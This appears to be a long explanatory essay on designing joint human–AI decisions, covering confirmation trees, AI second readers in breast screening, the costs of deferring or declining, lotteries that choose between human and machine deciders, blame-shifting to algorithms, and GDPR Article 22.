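The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human answers than the majority vote, mostly because a machine replaces one of the three voters. In the hard case above, the tree would need 1.49 people on average and the majority vote 2.50, a 40% reduction. The tree needs more human answers than one person working alone.

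The machine alone beat the tree on all six datasets, even though the researchers had set the machine's cut-off between "yes" and "no" to suit the tree. In five of the six, people agreed with one another more than with the machine, after allowing for chance, so two people who outvote the machine may be making the same mistake. These results support using the tree to improve decisions that a human must approve, but not adding people where an organisation could lawfully and safely let the machine decide alone.

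The cut-off also gives the designer some control over which errors the tree makes. If the machine labels every skin lesion malignant, two people must both say "benign" to overrule it. If it labels every lesion benign, both must say "malignant". Intermediate cut-offs give intermediate balances between missed cancers and false alarms, while a vote among three people gives only one balance.

### Compared with showing people the machine's answer

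*Beyond AI advice*, published in April 2026, compared the tree with the usual approach of showing one person the AI's answer. It used 41,809 recorded judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases, from ten datasets covering skin cancer, bowel lesions, online reviews, deepfakes, news headlines and rearrest. For the tree, the researchers again paired the answers of people who had worked without AI. For the usual approach, they used the final answers of people who had seen the AI's output.

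The tree was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. On four of them, the margin of error included zero. The comparison also favours the tree because it used a second person on 20% to 49% of cases, while advice always used only one.

The table below uses the study's average figures to show how each approach settled disagreements. Disagreements in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. The last column follows from those shares.

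| Who settles the disagreement | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's answer | 34% | 80% | about 52% |
| A second person who has not seen it | 71% | 47% | about 62% |
| A fair coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the AI | 100% | 0% | about 62% |

On average, a second person breaks the tie better than chance, by about 12 points on disagreements and four points on all cases. People who saw the AI's answer did barely better than a coin flip, because they often kept their own answers. But always taking the AI's side would have settled as many disagreements correctly as asking a second person.

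The choice of second person makes a large difference. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers divided them into low, middle and high performers. The tree beat advice by 5.6 to 17 points when a high performer broke the ties, depending on how good the first person was, but did worse than advice by one to three points when a low performer broke them. Some of this difference is luck, because the researchers ranked people by the same unaided answers they then used in the tree. Still, an organisation with a few strong experts would benefit from saving them for disagreements. In the hard case, a tiebreaker who is right 70% of the time would raise the tree's accuracy from 60% to 67%.

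Four of the datasets also included versions, 16 in all, in which the AI explained its answer. The tree was more accurate in 11 of them, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. In those three, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so the second person was barely better than a coin flip, and by the formula the tree would score about 70%. Participants who saw the AI's answer and knew its accuracy did six points better than the tree, but they would have done even better by always copying the AI.

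### The hardest items

Neither study separated out the cases that were hard for both people and machines, so we don't know which approach does better on them. *Beyond AI advice* separates cases by whether the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 12 points less accurate than advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. The tree is right on such a case only if both people are right. Even when the first person was right, the second agreed only 47% of the time, so many cases that misled the AI evidently misled people too.

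The study's formula for advice suggests that the tree's advantage could largely disappear on hard cases. On average, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements when it was right and in 20% when it was wrong. If those rates hold, and the human and the AI are each right 80% of the time, advice gives 82.2% accuracy and the tree 89.6%. When the human is right 55% of the time and the AI 60%, advice gives 59.8% and the tree 60.0%, a small gain for consulting a second person on half the cases.

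However, people may be worse at recognising good advice on hard cases than they are on average. The Serengeti volunteers followed right and wrong predictions about equally often. If people followed both in one disagreement out of six, advice would give only 55.8%, and the tree would be about four points ahead. The better approach therefore depends on whether people can still tell good advice from bad on cases they find hard. A designer can measure this by recording people's answers to hard cases before and after they see the machine's.

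Both studies also used people who didn't know they were breaking a tie. In a working system, someone who receives only disputed cases will realise they are difficult. That might make them more careful, or make them guess what the others said.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening has used human tiebreakers for years. In many European programmes, two specialists read each mammogram, and an arbitration or consensus meeting settles disagreements about whether to recall the woman for more tests. Replacing one specialist with an AI produces something close to the confirmation tree.

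Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using records from two London centres. After exclusions, they had mammograms from 45,602 women and knew who had developed cancer over the following 39 months. One arm used the original two human readers' decisions. The other kept the first reader and replaced the second with an AI system from Google. Twenty-two screening specialists, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 readings.

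Unlike the second person in the tree, these pairs saw the earlier answers. They looked at the images first, then at notes of what the human readers had said. In the AI arm, they also saw boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. One centre sent only disagreements to arbitration, while the other sent every case that either reader wanted to recall.

After arbitration, the AI arm recalled 49.2% of the women with cancer and the human arm 48.0%. Both figures are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI arm correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women and the human arm 96.5%. On both measures, the AI arm was no worse than the human arm within the five-point margin the researchers set in advance. The AI arm halved the number of ordinary readings, but arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% of women at one centre and from 11.3% to 13.8% at the other.

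The cancers the original screening missed come closest to hard cases. They appeared between screening rounds or at the next round, and the AI alone flagged fewer than three in ten of them. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. "Flagged" means at least one of the two readers wanted to recall the woman.

| Women | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled after arbitration | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled after arbitration |
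|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening | 349 | 325 (93%) | 352 | 326 (93%) |
| Cancer found later | 124 | 31 (25%) | 51 | 21 (41%) |
| No cancer | about 5,290 | about 1,435 (27%) | about 3,940 | about 1,570 (40%) |

Arbitration worked very well for cancers found at the original screening. For those found later, flagged women with cancer were no more likely to be recalled than flagged women without it, in either arm, so a lottery with the same odds of recall would have caught about as many. Adding the AI more than doubled the number of these later cancers flagged, but arbitration removed nearly all of the benefit.

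This is a hard test of the arbitrators, because the original screening did not act on the later cancers, and some may not have been visible yet. The AI had also often marked the wrong place in women who did have cancer. Arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, and the researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 of them. In 36, none of the AI's boxes marked the cancer. In another 20, the AI had marked it but had also drawn boxes elsewhere. Arbitrators could compare earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, and may have dismissed some cancers because nothing seemed to have changed.

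Arbitrators who overruled the AI were usually right. Of 3,124 healthy women whom the AI wanted to recall, arbitrators cleared 2,307, about 745 more than a coin flip would have. But 93% of all arbitrated readings came from healthy women, so an arbitrator who never recalled anyone would also be more accurate than a coin flip. In screening, whether arbitrators do better than chance depends on how many false alarms a programme will accept to find one more cancer.

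A programme can also use agreement to save work, as the tree does. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) describes a workflow that skips the second human reader when the first reader and the AI both classify a mammogram as negative. The investigators simulated this step and combined it with extra human review of women whom the AI flagged after routine double reading. Cancer detection rose by about one per 1,000 women, or 10.4%. The gain must have come from the extra review, since skipping a reader cannot increase detection.

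### What arbitrators see

Independent tiebreakers seem to be uncommon in screening. In Germany, the consensus conference includes the two original readers and at least one head radiologist, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists could see the AI's result in the consensus meeting but not during their first reading, so only the first readings were independent of it.

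Arbitrators may also treat an AI's flag differently from a colleague's. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial with 54,991 women, 5,480 had their mammograms reviewed in a consensus discussion after a radiologist or an AI flagged them. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone were recalled after discussion, compared with 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Cancer was found in 3.4% of the recalled women flagged by a radiologist and 22% of those flagged by the AI. Although women flagged by the AI were recalled only about a third as often, about ten per 1,000 of them were found to have cancer, compared with five per 1,000 of those flagged by a radiologist.

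They may have been too strict with the AI, or its flags may have been easier to sort into clear cancers and obvious false alarms. The investigators plan to check for cancers that the discussions missed, which should help distinguish between the two explanations.

In the confirmation tree, two humans can outvote the machine, but the same trial suggests that their agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement between one person and the machine. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that, of 629 women flagged by two radiologists but not by the AI, 360 were recalled after discussion, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. Of 632 women flagged by one radiologist and the AI, 244 were recalled, and 25% of those recalled had cancer.

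Knowing where an answer came from can also change what people do with it. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists another reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women. The marks came from either an AI or a radiologist, and the researchers randomly chose whether to reveal the source. Across both sources, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of 52 missed cancers, correcting just under half of the errors overall.

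For first readings that were equally good or bad, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the reading came from the AI. Revealing the source raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8%) than with a radiologist (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers didn't remove enough of them.

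## When is it better to postpone or default than to pick a decider?

When the human and the machine are both wrong, choosing between them can't correct the error. If the task has only two possible answers, they also agree whenever both are wrong, so a human tiebreaker never sees those cases. The designer can instead postpone the decision or use a *default*, an action fixed in advance for cases that nobody can settle.

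### The price of declining

Chow's rule, the special case of the deferral rule described earlier, compares the loss from declining with the expected loss from an error. If an error carries a loss of 1 and declining a loss of c, the system should decline whenever its best answer has at most a 1 − c chance of being right, according to *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). Suppose the better party is right on 60% of hard cases and a delay carries a loss of 0.3. Deciding now has an expected loss of 0.4, so waiting is better. Deciding now becomes better if the loss from delay exceeds 0.4, or if the better party is right more than 70% of the time.

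In the invented table of 100 hard cases, the machine alone makes 45 errors and the perfect chooser makes 25. Declining every case counts as 30 errors, so it beats the machine but not the perfect chooser. It would beat both if each declined case counted as less than 0.25 errors. Declining only the 45 disagreements is worse than declining every case, at 38.5 errors, because 25 of the 55 agreed answers are wrong.

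The loss assigned to declining has to include everything that happens afterwards. If the case comes back a week later and the better party is still right only 60% of the time, the total loss is 0.7. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) criticises work on declining for ignoring the people who eventually decide the rejected cases. *READY or Not* (2026) makes the same objection to judging business AI agents by how many cases they pass on. *CATWAY* (2026), which studies when a robot should ask about an unclear instruction, includes the later decision, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer reduces the loss from that decision by more than the question adds. By that test, a delay that adds a loss of 0.1 is worthwhile only if it raises accuracy from 60% to more than 70%.

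*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. The rule requires slightly less than that. With c at 0.3, the designer only needs to know whether the best answer's chance of being right is above or below 70%. But an overconfident machine that reports 75% confidence and is right 60% of the time will still answer cases it should decline.

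*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) uses a different trigger. Its system lists every answer it can't rule out at a chosen error rate, and refers the case to a person unless exactly one answer remains. The system was tested on 15 datasets in which one outcome, such as fraud or disease, was less common than the other. With a single error rate for all cases, the list could look reliable overall yet include the right answer for fewer than 1% of the uncommon cases. Setting the rate separately for each outcome raised that share by an average of 61.7 percentage points.

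### When one error is much worse than the other

Suppose missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and let the harm of a false alarm be 1. If the probability of disease is p, the expected harm is 1 − p from treating and 10p from not treating, so treating is better whenever p exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two harms. We can also use someone's threshold to work out how they weigh the two errors. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, which implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

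Many apparent ties at 50% therefore have a clear answer, because at that probability the expected loss is 0.5 from treating and 5 from not treating. The human and the machine can also disagree on the diagnosis but both support treatment. This happens if the human estimates a 40% chance of disease and the machine 55%, since both figures are far above 9%. The disease rate in disputed cases still needs to be checked, because it could be much lower than either estimate, as the rate of "yes" was in the nine-case example.

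A default can beat even a fairly good decider. Suppose a reviewer is wrong about 20% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. When half the patients are sick, the expected cost is 0.2 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.1, not counting the reviewer's pay. That is more than twice the expected cost of treating everyone, which is 0.5. A reviewer who leaned towards treatment would do better. Singh and colleagues count human error as part of the cost of review, but their formula for the highest price worth paying assumes a reviewer who is never wrong, so it overstates the value of review on hard cases.

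### Acting on one alarm or two

When the human and the machine each give only a yes-or-no answer, the designer can act if either flags a case or only if both do. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* reports that radiologists detected 69.9% of cancers and cleared 77.6% of healthy women, while an AI detected 67.1% and cleared 93.0%. If their errors were independent, acting on either flag would catch 90.1% of cancers (1 − 0.301 × 0.329) and clear 72.2% of healthy women. Requiring both would catch 46.9% and clear 98.4%.

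The better rule depends on how common the disease is. The table gives the total penalty for 10,000 women when a missed cancer counts as 10 and a false alarm counts as 1. Sixteen cancers in 10,000 is roughly the rate in the mammography study, and 2,000 is an invented figure for a group at much higher risk.

| Rule | 16 cancers | 2,000 cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Act on nobody | 160 | 20,000 |
| Act if both raise the alarm | about 240 | about 10,740 |
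| Act if either raises the alarm | about 2,790 | about 4,210 |
| Act on everybody | about 9,980 | 8,000 |

In the first column, recalling nobody gives the lowest expected loss, because even a double alarm means cancer only about 5% of the time, which is below the 9% threshold. Screening programmes recall women at lower probabilities than that, so they must consider a missed cancer far worse than ten false alarms.

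With these costs and error rates, acting on either alarm is better than requiring both when more than 5.7% of the women have cancer. Following the AI alone beats both rules when between about 3% and 8% have cancer. Above 42%, acting on every woman regardless of the alarms is best.

A designer should use the prevalence among the hard cases, which may differ greatly from the prevalence in the whole population. Error rates are probably higher among the hard cases too. If the human and the machine tend to miss the same cancers, acting whenever either one raises an alarm will catch fewer than 90% of them. An alarm also doesn't have to lead straight to action. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, it led only to a discussion between two radiologists.

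### Information worth waiting for

A delay helps only if it brings something that could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer expressed this in medicine as two thresholds for the probability of disease. A test can't change the decision below the lower threshold, where even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment, or above the upper one, where even a negative result wouldn't justify withholding it.

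Suppose a test detects 70% of sick patients and clears 95% of healthy ones, and treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 9%. For a patient with a 50% chance of disease, a negative result lowers the chance to 24%, so the doctor should treat either way and can skip the test. For a patient at 15%, a negative result lowers it to about 5%, so the doctor should treat only if the test is positive. This test is useful only when the chance of disease before testing is between about 0.7% and 24%. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies the same reasoning to HIV patients in Uganda with suspected tuberculosis, some of whom are so likely to have it that a negative result should not stop treatment.

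The missing information may be easy to get. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. Their best image classifier identified the cause about 55% of the time, while a classifier that used the arm's force measurements did so 99% of the time. Pathak and Krishna did not test whether a person watching the arm could do better than the image classifier.

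In their cost model, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 in all, and a question to a person costs 3. They assumed that the person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% of the time and wrongly 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected costs are

acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p

The robot should therefore ask when p is below about 0.59. At p = 0.55, the expected loss is about 5.2 for asking and 5.5 for acting. Acting on a diagnosis that is right 99% of the time has an expected loss of 1.1, so consulting the force sensor first is best if doing so adds a loss of less than about 4.

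The six small vision-language models tested did not choose this way. A fourfold change in the cost of a question did not affect how often they asked. Moving the option "cannot be determined" from last to first in the list cut refusals from 78–100% to at most 6% in three of six combinations of model and failure type. If a designer lets such a model decide when to decline, its decisions may depend on little more than the layout of the prompt.

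New information can also change who should decide. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) show how to choose a decider and a source of information together. For each possible decider, the designer finds the source that gives the lowest total of expected errors and fees, then picks the decider with the lowest total. Suppose the human errs on 45% of cases and the machine on 40%, and a laboratory result with a fee of 0.05 would lower these rates to 25% and 38%. The lowest total is 0.30 for the human, with the result, and 0.40 for the machine, without it. The human should therefore decide, despite having the higher error rate before the result.

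Some systems gather information in steps, choosing what to get at each one. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) learns when another kind of medical evidence is worth its cost. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) sets a similar task in a simulated clinic, where one language model questions another that plays the patient. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems that can answer, ask or abstain. It notes that only uncertainty that affects the decision matters, so the best question may not be about what the system is least sure of.

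An agent can keep working while it waits for a person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for a missing requirement or ask a busy person for it. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask, and keep searching while the person is unavailable if success is still likely enough. In one worked example, the agent gives up searching after five failures.

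Little work combines deferral with the option to decline. The closest is *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025), in which a small language model passes a question to a larger one when its confidence is low, and declines when its confidence is very low. Declining early saves the cost of calling the larger model, which would probably struggle too because the models' confidence tends to rise and fall together. However, every decider in that system is a language model. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) adds a person after the two models to make the final decision. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) leaves step-by-step choices between deferring and abstaining to future work.

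### Investigating the case together

*A²C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for security teams facing attacks that neither their software nor their analysts recognise. One program checks whether an alert resembles the classifier's training data. If it does, the classifier decides. Otherwise the alert goes to a human expert. If the expert can't settle it, the expert and an AI assistant investigate together, running further analyses and consulting reports on known threats until the expert reaches a decision.

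To test the system, the researchers divided the categories in four datasets into those the classifier knew, those only the expert might know, and those neither knew. They simulated the expert and assumed that joint investigation would resolve 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the cases that reached it. The table gives the system's scores on two datasets with the most capable simulated expert.

| Assumed share resolved | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Network attacks (KDDCup99) |
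|---|---|---|
| No joint investigation | 64.75% | 35.18% |
| 50% | 72.99% | 65.71% |
| 75% | 77.12% | 80.97% |
| 90% | 79.59% | 90.13% |
| 100% | 81.24% | 96.24% |

The gains follow directly from the share of cases assumed to be resolved. Resolving every case adds 61.06 points on network attacks, and resolving half adds 30.53. Nobody measured how many cases a real expert and assistant would resolve.

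In a second experiment, the language model GPT-4 played the assistant and three analysts with different levels of experience. Each assistant-analyst pair examined one example each of seven unfamiliar attacks and scored half a point for advising caution. The best score, 85.7%, came from five correct answers and two recommendations of caution. When the analysts had background only on attacks the classifier already knew, the three pairs together gave four correct answers out of 21. All seven examples were attacks, so an analyst who always reported an attack would have scored 100%.

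Real people have corrected far fewer of the errors they shared with an AI, 5.5% in the trivia tournaments and about 18% in the colorectal study. Xu and colleagues' two forms of help brought no clear gain over the AI alone.

If the better party is right 60% of the time, an investigation that corrects 5.5% of that party's errors and introduces no new ones prevents 2.2 errors per hundred cases. It is worthwhile only if it costs less per case than 2.2% of the cost of an error. If it corrected half of the errors, it could cost up to 20%.

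### When these options are closed

Waiting does more harm when a case is urgent. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time, and a test that would settle the case takes three hours. If each hour of delay does a tenth as much harm as a wrong decision, the system should wait. If each hour does a fifth as much harm, it should decide now. When one kind of error is worse than the other, that difference may still point to an answer. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill and requires quick action.

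*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* defines the treatment threshold for cases where the doctor has exhausted the available diagnostic evidence. Waiting then does harm of its own and doesn't make an error less likely, unless the illness develops in a way that reveals the answer.

The default may also be harmful. Leaving a patient untreated is a default, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that it does more harm when the patient is severely ill. Treating everyone can be just as bad if the treatment is toxic, as with chemotherapy for a suspicious shadow on the lung. According to Microsoft's design guidance for AI systems, a fallback may also start too late, or the person taking over may not know what to do. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is back at 50%, and a case at 50% that can't wait still needs a decider.

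## Who answers for a decision assigned by lot?

When a case can't wait, a lottery can choose whether a person or a machine decides it. If the machine is chosen and the decision turns out badly, the person affected may ask why a machine made it. Several philosophers and legal scholars think "it won the draw" can be a good reason, though it can sound like no reason at all.

### When reasons run out

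In *Taming Chance*, Elster (1987) describes three situations in which reasons don't single out one option. The options may be exactly equal, like two candidates with the same number of votes. They may be equal as far as anyone knows, and finding the difference may take more effort than it is worth. Or they may be impossible to compare, like a general's and a factory worker's past contributions to society. A tie between a human and a machine is usually of the second kind, since one is probably a little better but finding out which could take thousands of cases.

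Elster claims only that we might as well draw lots in these situations. Other arbitrary rules would also produce a decision, but many accidentally favour some people. Choosing the tallest person, for example, would reward tall people, who already tend to earn more. An office that gave the machine every tied claim filed after 6 p.m. would treat people who work during the day differently from everyone else.

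In *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010), Stone traces Elster's arguments to a single "sanitizing effect": a lottery uses no reasons, so bad reasons can't influence it, though good ones can't either. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone concludes that a lottery is proper when the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. Lotteries also suit choices between people with equally strong claims. In *Lotteries, Justice and Probability* (2009), Stone argues that a lottery's fairness depends partly on the intentions of whoever runs it, because the result alone doesn't show whether anyone was favoured.

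Choosing the decider by lot excludes fewer reasons than choosing the outcome by lot. If staff at a benefits office assigned tied claims by hand, they could send applicants they dislike to whichever decider refuses more often. A draw would prevent this. But the chosen decider still decides for reasons, so a prejudice in the human or in the machine's training data can affect the answer.

Two people with identical claims also have the same chance of getting each decider, but they may receive different answers. Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that a lottery can be justified to those who lose only if, in addition to equal chances, the result could easily have gone the other way and they could have won. In the invented table of 100 hard cases, the human and the machine gave the same answer 55 times. Someone refused in one of those cases would have been refused whichever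 decider was drawn, so the office has to justify the refusal by the reasons for it.

The main objection is that a lottery is improper while there are still relevant reasons to be found. *Why Be Random?* (2019) describes the view that two options always differ in some way, and that further reflection will reveal the difference. It also quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin flip.

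Elster replies that the search may lose more than it gains, and that people who keep searching anyway prefer the "rituals of reason" to admitting reason's limits. Duxbury, in *Random Justice*, makes a similar argument about the law, where he thinks people undervalue lotteries because they care more about the process than the outcome. Times Higher Education's *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling* (1999) illustrates Duxbury's subject with a custody dispute. One parent has a fine house near good schools, and the other has more time and a better relationship with the daughter, who has no clear preference. A longer hearing might not settle which parent should have custody.

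But Elster thinks his argument works best where the aim is a gain for society, as in hiring. Where need is the criterion, he doubts that the differences between people are often large enough to detect yet too small to be worth detecting. Many hard cases in medicine and welfare concern need, so the objection is stronger there. It is also strong when finding the missing reason takes little work. If a day spent checking past records would show that the machine does better on a certain kind of claim, the designer shouldn't draw lots for those claims.

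### Accepting the tie but refusing the coin

Even people who agree that the reasons are balanced often reject a lottery. *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) showed this in ten experiments, mostly with Dutch students. In the first, a car crash has critically injured a man of 32 and a woman of 69, and the hospital has one free place in intensive care. The man caused the crash, but he has longer to live. One group judged which of these two arguments was stronger, or whether they were equal. Another group chose whether to save the man, save the woman or toss a coin.

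The table shows the results of this experiment and several variations.

| Scenario | Judged the reasons equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Crash victims | 59% | 17% |
| Crash victims, asked what is fairest | 76% | 36% |
| Two patients, one kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Crash victims, doctors firmly opposed | 72% | 48% |
| Crash victims, asked if there is a better option than chance | 57% | 40% |
| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
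| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

The gap was large when lives were at stake, but not statistically significant for the article or the evening out. Stressing that the doctors were deadlocked made the coin flip more acceptable, but about half still refused it.

The wording made a larger difference. In another version of the crash scenario, 30% chose to toss a coin, 67% chose to "use a random device", and 78% chose to give both victims an equal chance. All three describe the same policy. An organisation that surveys the public about "equal chances" may therefore find much more support than it will have once people hear how the draw works.

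Participants also became more tolerant of the coin when they had reason to distrust the doctor. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated tossing a coin for the kidney at 3.7, and at 5.5 when the doctor was distantly related to one of the patients. This fits Stone's account, since tossing a coin would now keep a bad reason, the family tie, out of the decision.

These results don't transfer directly to a lottery that chooses whether a human or a machine decides. In most of the experiments the coin picked the outcome, and none of them offered a machine as decider. In the closest one, the doctors had to use some random procedure. Of 81 participants, 28 preferred the coin and 24 preferred to let a nurse decide.

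Courts treat drawing lots to decide a case very differently from drawing lots to choose the judge. Keren and Teigen mention a New York judge who was censured for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. *Randomization in Adjudication* (Samaha, 2009) ranks deciding a case this way among the most serious forms of judicial misconduct, but it also reports that American courts assign cases to judges by lottery hundreds of thousands of times a year. People seem to accept a draw between deciders when each will give the case proper consideration. It is an open question whether they would see a machine as that kind of decider.

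### Choices with no right answer

The crash scenario also differs from most hard cases in that the participants weren't missing any facts. They had to decide how to weigh fault against years of life, which no measurement could settle.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2026) is about choices of this kind. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equal. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose someone can't choose between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. If the two were equal, cutting ten euros from the Lisbon flight would settle it. If the person still has no preference after the price cut, the options are incommensurable.

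Wang argues that most AI agents with several goals can't recognise a hard choice. Some combine the goals into one score, which always produces a winner or an exact tie. Others list every option that can't be improved on one goal without losing on another, but that list can include options that are equal and options that are clearly worse overall. Wang suggests giving an agent several acceptable scoring rules with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the rules give different results. Nobody has tested this yet.

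Once an agent has recognised a hard choice, Wang sees three ways to deal with it:

- The agent defers to a human. This is often too slow. A self-driving car that handed every such choice back to its driver would be dangerous.
- The agent picks arbitrarily, most likely at random. This is fast and cheap and perhaps fairer, but it seems wrong for grave choices.
- The agent resolves the choice by changing its own goals until it prefers one option, as a person might after long thought. No current technology does this in the way people do, and a machine that could revise its goals might also revise them in ways nobody wants.

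Wang adds that randomising breaks the link between an agent's internal state and its choice, which partly releases the agent from accountability. This matters only if a machine can be accountable, which most philosophers doubt. Randomising doesn't release the people who installed the lottery. Keren and Teigen similarly argue that whoever decides to toss a coin is responsible for tossing it, but they find it much less clear who is responsible for how it lands.

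The harm a lottery can do depends on which of the two kinds of difficulty is involved. A Serengeti photograph either contains an animal or doesn't, so picking the weaker decider produces more wrong answers, and a sharper picture would help. If two options are incommensurable, neither choice is an error and more information won't help. The question then is who has the right to set the priorities, and Wang notes that we may want to reserve some of those choices for humans even if machines could make them. Some cases involve both difficulties. Doctors allocating a liver may be unsure how long each patient would survive with it and how much a longer life should count against a more urgent need.

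The experiments on coin tosses mostly concern conflicts of value, so they provide little evidence about cases where a right answer exists but is unknown. Keren and Teigen do mention an unpublished experiment in which a doctor can't decide between two treatments for a single cancer patient and tosses a coin. Participants disliked that too, but the paper gives no figures.

### Shifting blame to a machine

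When Lufthansa's ticket prices jumped in 2017, the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can hide behind them.

Their 149 participants first solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to use answers from another source, which was another person for 76 participants and an algorithm for the other 73. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many errors as the people in the room. One puzzle was then picked at random, and the other participant earned extra money if the chosen answer to it was right. Participants also said how much they would add to or take from the pay of the person who had chosen for them, up to €4 either way. They gave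 an amount for each possible choice and result before learning what had happened.

| Average reward after a wrong answer | Own answer used | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative was a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
| Alternative was a machine | €0.85 | €1.30 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to a machine received 44 cents more than people who had failed by themselves, a statistically significant difference. Delegating to a person made no significant difference. After a right answer, neither kind of delegation had a significant effect.

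This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared rewards only within each group and didn't test whether the 44 cents differed significantly from the 10 cents in the other group. The significant result was one of four comparisons, and it barely passed the usual threshold (p = 0.041). Participants also took little advantage of the effect, since 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to a person, a difference that chance could explain.

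The experiment also doesn't show how lotteries affect blame, because everyone who delegated had chosen to. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* describes tossing a coin as another form of delegation, and cites research in which people delegate to avoid blame. A draw between human and machine might therefore reduce blame both because a machine answered and because nobody picked it. Or it might increase blame, if the person harmed thinks the organisation didn't care enough to choose. An experiment could distinguish these effects by adding a third group in which a draw decides whose answers count.

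### What the law allows

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a ban on such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, need explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

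The article doesn't mention lotteries, but it applies to each decision separately. If the draw assigns a case to the machine and nobody reviews its answer, that decision is solely automated, even if a human had an even chance of making it. So the organisation needs one of the exceptions for every case in the lottery. The contract exception requires automation to be necessary, which will be hard to show for half of the tied cases when humans decide the other half. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing this exception even where a human could have made the decision, so a designer should check whether that change has become law.

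Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can demand human intervention and contest the decision. People mostly contest refusals, so this right changes the lottery's effect. Suppose half of the applicants deserve a yes, and the human and the machine are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. If everyone the machine refuses asks for human review, the share of deserving applicants who are refused falls from 40% to 16%, but the share of undeserving ones who are approved rises from 40% to 64%, so accuracy on the cases assigned to the machine stays at 60%.

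In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. The organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such a decision unless it uses sensitive data. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A lottery that sometimes makes the machine the sole decider is therefore easier to justify in the UK for decisions such as ordinary credit applications, but not much easier in medicine.

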